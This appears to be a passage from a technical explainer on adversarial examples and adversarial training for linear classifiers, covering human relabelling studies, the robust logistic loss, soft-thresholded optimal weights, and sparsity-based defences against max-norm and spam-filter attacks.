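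For photographs and digits, the correct label is usually what people see in the picture, so experiments can test whether a small change alters that label.

### Small changes that people relabel

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered to change what people see without changing the model's answer. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for a similar training image of a different digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to fit, and moved the original towards it as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

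| ε | Relabelled after the program's changes | Relabelled after changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The proof was correct, but on the digits altered by hand, the network's labels matched people's only 12% of the time, because it kept the original label even after the picture had become a different digit.

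A change of 0.4 can't push a black or white MNIST pixel past mid-grey, so a classifier that first rounded every pixel to black or white would be almost unaffected by it. A person looking at the same image sees new strokes at a brightness of 0.4 and old ones faded to 0.6, and may well read a different digit.

Training against attacks made networks less likely to match people's new labels on the digits that people relabelled. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of these digits, and a network trained on attacks of that size never did. The comparison rests on few images, because people relabelled at most about a quarter of the digits at this size, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of training strengths.

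These results give only a little reason to doubt that the 3s and 7s kept their original class in the ε = 0.25 attack on logistic regression. Even at ε = 0.3, changes designed to mislead people usually failed, and the sign perturbation isn't designed for that. Most of the 99% error rate therefore probably comes from the model misclassifying images that still belong to their original class.

How people classify a changed photograph depends strongly on the direction of the change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 30 over 150,528 pixel values, or about 20 grey levels per value if spread evenly. Changes computed from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but those computed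 from a network trained on attacked images altered about 90% of answers and could steer people to a chosen wrong animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

Attacks on ordinary networks come close to preserving the class a person sees in the image, while attacks on robust networks often change it. Similarly, the better a linear classifier aligns with the true rule, the more an attack on it must change the true score.

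This affects how we should read robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation size, ε = 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.7% accuracy at this size, a record at the time, and examined the 2,629 test images it still got wrong. They judged that 727 of these images no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those 727, most human raters made the same wrong choice as the network. They estimated human accuracy under this attack at about 90%, assuming that people would get all the other images right.

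That estimate is rough. The raters were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4. The network had also misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so some of the 727 may have been hard to label from the start. But the raters were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attack must have changed what they saw in many of them.

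A better measure of the change's size than the max norm would help, but finding a perfect one is no easier than classifying images perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if images of the same class were always closer together under some distance than images of different classes, one could classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

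## Training a linear model against the attack

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst-case altered inputs instead of the original ones. With a deep network, this means attacking every training example repeatedly, because the worst change depends on the weights, which keep changing during training. With a linear model, the worst change of size ε lowers every margin by exactly ε||w||₁, so we can write down the loss on the attacked input without searching for the worst change.

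### The robust logistic loss

With ε||w||₁ subtracted from the margin, the logistic loss becomes the robust logistic loss,

log(1 + exp(ε||w||₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the training examples. The average is convex in w and b, so training cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the global minimum.

Goodfellow and colleagues printed the formula with the label in the wrong place, as log(1 + exp(y(ε||w||₁ − w·x − b))). The printed version agrees with the correct one for class +1, but for class −1 it adds ε||w||₁ to the margin instead of subtracting it. For example, the two-pixel classifier with weights (3, −2) and bias −0.5 gives the image (0.2, 0.5), from class −1, a margin of 0.9 and a loss of 0.34. An attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin to 0.4 and raises the loss to 0.51, but the printed formula gives a loss of 0.22.

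Training with the printed formula would give no benefit, because ε||w||₁ appears only in the combination b − ε||w||₁, and training can cancel it by raising the bias. The weights then come out exactly as in ordinary training, and the higher bias moves the boundary closer to class −1. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the formula with the label in the right place.

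### Inside the loss or added to it

A common way to keep weights small is to add an ℓ1 penalty, λ||w||₁, to the average loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The robust loss also contains ||w||₁, but inside the logarithm, which changes how strongly it pulls the weights towards zero.

If we increase the absolute value of one weight by a tiny amount h, an ℓ1 penalty always adds λh to the loss. The attack term in the robust loss adds εh·σ(−m) for each example, where m is the margin after the attack and σ(−m) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. This probability is 0.88 at m = −2, 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once the attacked examples are well on the right side of the boundary, the attack term adds almost nothing, while the ℓ1 penalty still adds λh. If the model can't fit the attacked examples, the attack term keeps adding close to εh for each one, and Goodfellow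 and colleagues warn that adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also compares the two methods on maxout networks. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but with an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the network's error on its own training images above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit. The effects of ε = 0.25 and λ = 0.0025 can be closer than the numbers suggest. In a linear model that gives the wrong class an average probability of 1% under attack, both push the weights toward zero exactly as hard.

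The ordinary penalty corresponds to a different attacker. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) draws on a 2009 theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor about support vector machines. In the theorem, the attacker has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the worst total hinge loss under max-norm changes is the ordinary total plus c||w||₁. Some example is always on the wrong side of the boundary, and the attacker can use the whole budget on it, because any reduction in its margin adds to the loss. An attacker with a separate limit of ε for each example can't concentrate the changes this way, and has to waste some of them on examples that are already safe.

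### The best weights for Gaussian classes

If we know how the features are distributed, we can find the most robust weights without training. For independent normal features with means yμᵢ and standard deviation σ, and equally common classes, they are the weights that maximize the robust accuracy

Φ((w·μ − ε||w||₁) / (σ||w||₂)).

Each weight should have the same sign as μᵢ, since the opposite sign would lower w·μ without reducing either norm. The numerator then becomes a sum of the terms |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). A feature with |μᵢ| below ε makes a negative contribution to this sum and also increases the denominator, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the fraction is a dot product divided by the length of w, which is largest when |wᵢ| is proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. The best weights are therefore

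wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It moves every class-mean entry towards zero by ε and stops at zero.

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues prove that these weights are the best for any linear classifier in this problem. If one class is more common than the other, only the bias changes. They also prove that minimizing the expected robust logistic loss gives the same weights when the classes are equally common. With three classes whose means are −μ, 0 and μ, a classifier that uses the middle class needs a threshold of 2ε, because neighbouring means are half as far apart as −μ and μ.

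Take five features with means (2, 1.2, −0.9, 0.6, 0.5), a standard deviation of 1 and an attack of size ε = 0.8.

| Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.2, −0.9, 0.6, 0.5), the class means | 99.6% | 84.9% |
| (2, 1.2, −0.9, 0, 0), without the two weakest features | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| (1.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0, 0), the shrunken means | 99.0% | 89.8% |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the strongest feature alone | 97.7% | 88.5% |

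Shrinking the means reduces errors under attack from 15.1% to 10.2%, but more than doubles the errors on ordinary inputs, from 0.44% to 0.96%. Deleting the two weakest features gives most of the gain in robustness, and shrinking the other weights adds another 1.5 percentage points. At ε = 2 or more, no linear classifier can do better than guessing, because even the strongest feature is too weak.

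Training against the attack lowers standard accuracy only slightly here because most of the accuracy comes from the strongest feature. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, 10,000 weak features give an accuracy of 99.9%, but a robust classifier cannot use them and reaches only 95%.

### What gradient descent finds

In practice, programmers train the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Feng and Paudice studied training sets that some linear classifier can label correctly even after the worst attack. On such data, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the weight direction that maximizes the smallest margin after the attack, for weights of a given Euclidean length. A support vector machine would produce the same boundary if it separated the boxes of allowed changes around the training examples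 instead of the examples themselves. An earlier proof of this convergence required step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of features grows.

Convergence can be very slow. The remaining error in direction after t steps is of order (ln ln t)/(ln t), and Feng and Paudice give a two-example dataset for which the error approaches exactly this value. The formula gives 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion.

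Even the loss can take arbitrarily long to fall. For any number of steps T above a minimum set by ε, Feng and Paudice construct a single training example with one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ features equal to 1/(4T²), which is less than ε. The best weight for every small feature is zero, but the pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a weight gets close, so steps of a fixed size carry it back and forth across zero. One such weight adds little to the loss, but there are so many that the loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive number, whatever the step size. If training continues forever on any fixed training set of this kind, the loss does go to zero, though it keeps rising from time to time. The construction is extreme, since T = 100 already requires 1.6 billion small features.

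Small weights that jump between positive and negative can also be misleading. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) trained a classifier with a single feature of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, using a linear loss equal to minus the margin. If ε is 1.5, an average step lowers a positive weight by 0.5 units and raises a negative one by 2.5, so the weight is positive about five sixths of the time. Any positive weight, however small, gives the best possible standard accuracy of 84.13%. Hayes found an accuracy of 84.06% even with ε = 20, where the attack puts almost every training example on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

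This isn't evidence that training with a huge ε is safe. By the same calculation, the weight is positive only 52.5% of the time at ε = 20, and a run that ended on a negative weight would have had an accuracy of about 16%. Hayes also cautions that results about linear classifiers and Gaussian data may not carry over to real images, since a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with very large attacks didn't keep its accuracy.

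### When more data hurts

Robust training usually needs more data than ordinary training. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves a lower limit on the error any method can achieve with a given amount of data, and shows that an efficient method reaches it. This limit, and therefore the amount of data needed, depends on a signal-to-noise ratio that accounts for how much signal is left after the attack.

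Extra data can make a robustly trained model worse on ordinary test inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) distinguishes three cases by the strength of the attacker. More data always helps against a weak attacker but hurts against a strong one, except perhaps when the training set is still very small. With an attacker of intermediate strength, the test loss can fall, rise and then fall again as the training set grows, a pattern called double descent.

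Soft thresholding may explain this. The proofs use a linear loss, as Hayes notes, and with that loss training compares the average of yxᵢ for each feature in the training data with ε. If every weight must lie between −1 and 1, training sets a feature's weight to 1 when its average is above ε, to −1 when it is below −ε, and to 0 otherwise. For a feature with a true mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected weight is as follows.

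| Training inputs | Expected weight at ε = 0.2 | Expected weight at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At ε = 0.4, the feature is too weak to justify any weight, but in a small sample its average often exceeds ε by chance, so the model uses it. With more data this happens less often, and the model stops using a feature that helped on ordinary inputs. If some features are slightly stronger than ε and others weaker, the model can stop using the weaker ones before it has enough data to learn the stronger ones, which produces the double descent.

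Under an attack of size 0.4, this feature hurts the classifier more than it helps, so dropping it makes the classifier more robust. The test loss gets worse because it is measured on unattacked inputs.

### Why random noise is a poor substitute

A simpler defence would be to add random noise of size ε to the training inputs. In a linear classifier, this has almost no effect. The noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the average margin stays the same. Because the logistic loss curves upwards, the average loss does rise slightly, by about

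½ σ(m) σ(−m) ε²||w||₂²,

where m is now the ordinary margin and the noise moves each feature up or down by ε at random.

For a classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05 and an image with a margin of 3, the ordinary loss is 0.0486. Noise with ε = 0.1 raises it to 0.0490, but the sign perturbation of the same size raises it to 1.26. Training on noise also favours the wrong weights, because it penalizes the sum of their squares, which is smallest when the classifier spreads its weight over many features, whereas training against the max-norm attack penalizes the sum of their absolute values.

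The maxout experiments of 2014 support the same conclusion for neural networks, since training on noise gave almost no protection and adversarial training gave a great deal. In the adversarial training, half of the loss came from ordinary images and half from images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. This also reduced the error rate of a smaller version of the network on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

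Goodfellow and colleagues noted that when a network is trained against the attack, the gradient doesn't capture how the attack would change in response to new weights, because the sign function is flat except where it jumps. A linear model avoids this problem as long as no weight crosses zero, since the worst change to the input then stays the same and the gradient of the robust loss is exact.

### Attackers who change only a few features

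Sparse weights, most of which are zero, work well against an attacker who makes small changes to every feature. A spammer who adds a few words to a message makes large changes to a few features, so the best defence is different. Robust training penalizes a different norm of the weights for each kind of limit on the attacker's changes.

| Attacker's limit of ε | Loss of margin | Weights that robust training favours |
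|---|---|---|
| Max norm | ε times the sum of the absolute weights | Few nonzero weights |
| Euclidean norm | ε times the Euclidean norm of the weights | Weights without extremes, as in an ordinary support vector machine |
| ℓ1 norm | ε times the largest absolute weight | Many weights of equal size |

For example, suppose that four features provide evidence of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the true class. A sparse classifier that uses only the first, with a weight of 1, has a margin of 1. A classifier that gives all four a weight of 1 has a margin of 2.5. A max-norm attacker needs ε = 1 to reduce the sparse classifier's margin to zero, but only ε = 0.625 for the classifier that uses all four features. An ℓ1 attacker also needs ε = 1 for the sparse classifier, but needs ε = 2.5 for the other.

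Spam filters show the danger of relying on a few heavy weights. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate messages, partly because users had labelled some messages wrongly. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

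The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, but it also had much heavier weights. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that a total of −1 would get the median blocked spam message through. On this scale, the word or other feature that helped the spammer most contributed −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter but only −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. The maximum entropy filter was therefore potentially easier to fool, if the spammer could find its heaviest weights.

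A spammer who can't test messages on the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words didn't help, because so many spam messages already contained them that they made a message look more like spam. Common English words helped, but the spammer usually needed around a thousand or more. The best guesses were words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam. With the best source of ordinary English for each filter, about 112 of these words got the median spam message past the naive Bayes filter and 149 past the maximum entropy filter. The best source for one filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer who didn't know which filter was in use might need several hundred words. A spammer who could send test messages could find better words, and 30 of those were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter.

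Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests, especially when the filter counted recent messages more heavily. Retraining works because the filter learns that spammers have started to use the good words. Spreading the weights more evenly across words works differently, by limiting how much any one word can change the filter's score.

Demontis and colleagues tested that idea on spam and on malware in PDF files. The spam filter used 200 informative terms, and the attacker could add or remove any of them. The malware detector counted 114 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing one might break the file. As the theory predicts, support vector machines that penalized the largest absolute weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The tests were small, with 500 training examples in each of five repetitions, but the advantage appeared in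 both applications.

Equal weights have a practical drawback, which is that the classifier has to compute every feature. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed the octagonal penalty,

(1 − ρ)||w||₁ + ρ||w||∞,

where ||w||∞ is the largest absolute weight and ρ is between 0 and 1. The first term sets weights to zero and the second keeps the others from becoming too large. The resulting classifiers had far fewer nonzero weights and were still reasonably secure against attacks on a few features.

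How even the weights should be also depends on what the attacker can do to each feature. In the malware test, an attacker who can only add keywords benefits only from negative weights, so large positive weights do no harm. Suppose the attacker has a fixed total budget, and changing feature i by one unit uses aᵢ of it. Lowd and Meek showed in earlier work on linear classifiers that the attacker should then use the budget on the feature with the highest ratio of |wᵢ| to aᵢ. Robust training against such an attacker would therefore penalize the largest of these ratios and allow larger weights on features that are harder to fake.

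### Removing features before classification

One can simplify the image before classifying it, instead of relying on training to find sparse weights. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) did this for handwritten 3s and 7s in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*. They described each image as a combination of small localized patterns called wavelets and kept only the 2% with the largest coefficients. They then classified the simplified image with a linear support vector machine.

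| Attack | Accuracy without simplification | Accuracy with simplification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Designed without knowledge of the simplification | 0% | 97.31% |
| Designed with knowledge of the simplification | 0% | 94.62% |

Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, but their pixels ran from −1 to 1, so the attack was equivalent to 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 32 grey levels. A plain linear classifier can thus get every 3 and 7 wrong at half the attack size they used.

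The figure of 94.62% probably overstates robust accuracy. The attack behind it assumes that the system keeps the same wavelets after the image changes. Under that assumption, the whole system is linear for a given image, and the sign formula gives the best attack. But a small change can also affect which wavelets the system keeps, and a search that took this into account might lower accuracy further. Marzi and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fails when the system keeps too many wavelets, and that repeated attacks then do better.

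A fixed simplification avoids the problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Sparse PCA allows each sum to use only a few pixels. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared the two. If a matrix W computes the sums and a linear classifier then gives them weights u, the two steps together are just a linear classifier with pixel weights Wᵀu. The label therefore can't change as long as

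margin > ε||Wᵀu||₁.

This is a guarantee against every attack of size ε. Sparse sums tend to make the ℓ1 norm smaller. A component with a Euclidean norm of 1 can have an ℓ1 norm of up to 28 if it uses all 784 pixels, but only up to about 6.2 if it uses 39 of them (about 5%). Sparsity can also reduce the margin, so it doesn't always strengthen the guarantee.

Steunou and colleagues measured accuracy with a small neural network that classified the sums, so the linear guarantee doesn't apply to their results. On MNIST, under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Both versions were almost equally accurate on unaltered digits. Sparse PCA also did better on greyscale images of aeroplanes and frogs, though both versions were less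 accurate on those than on digits.

Adversarial training can produce a similar sparsity in neural networks without any preprocessing. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel of a given image affects a network's output. After training against max-norm attacks, these maps concentrate on fewer pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains this for networks with one hidden layer and a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers, one that minimizes the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity among them. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere, and this quantity becomes ||w||₁ plus a multiple of ||w||₂.
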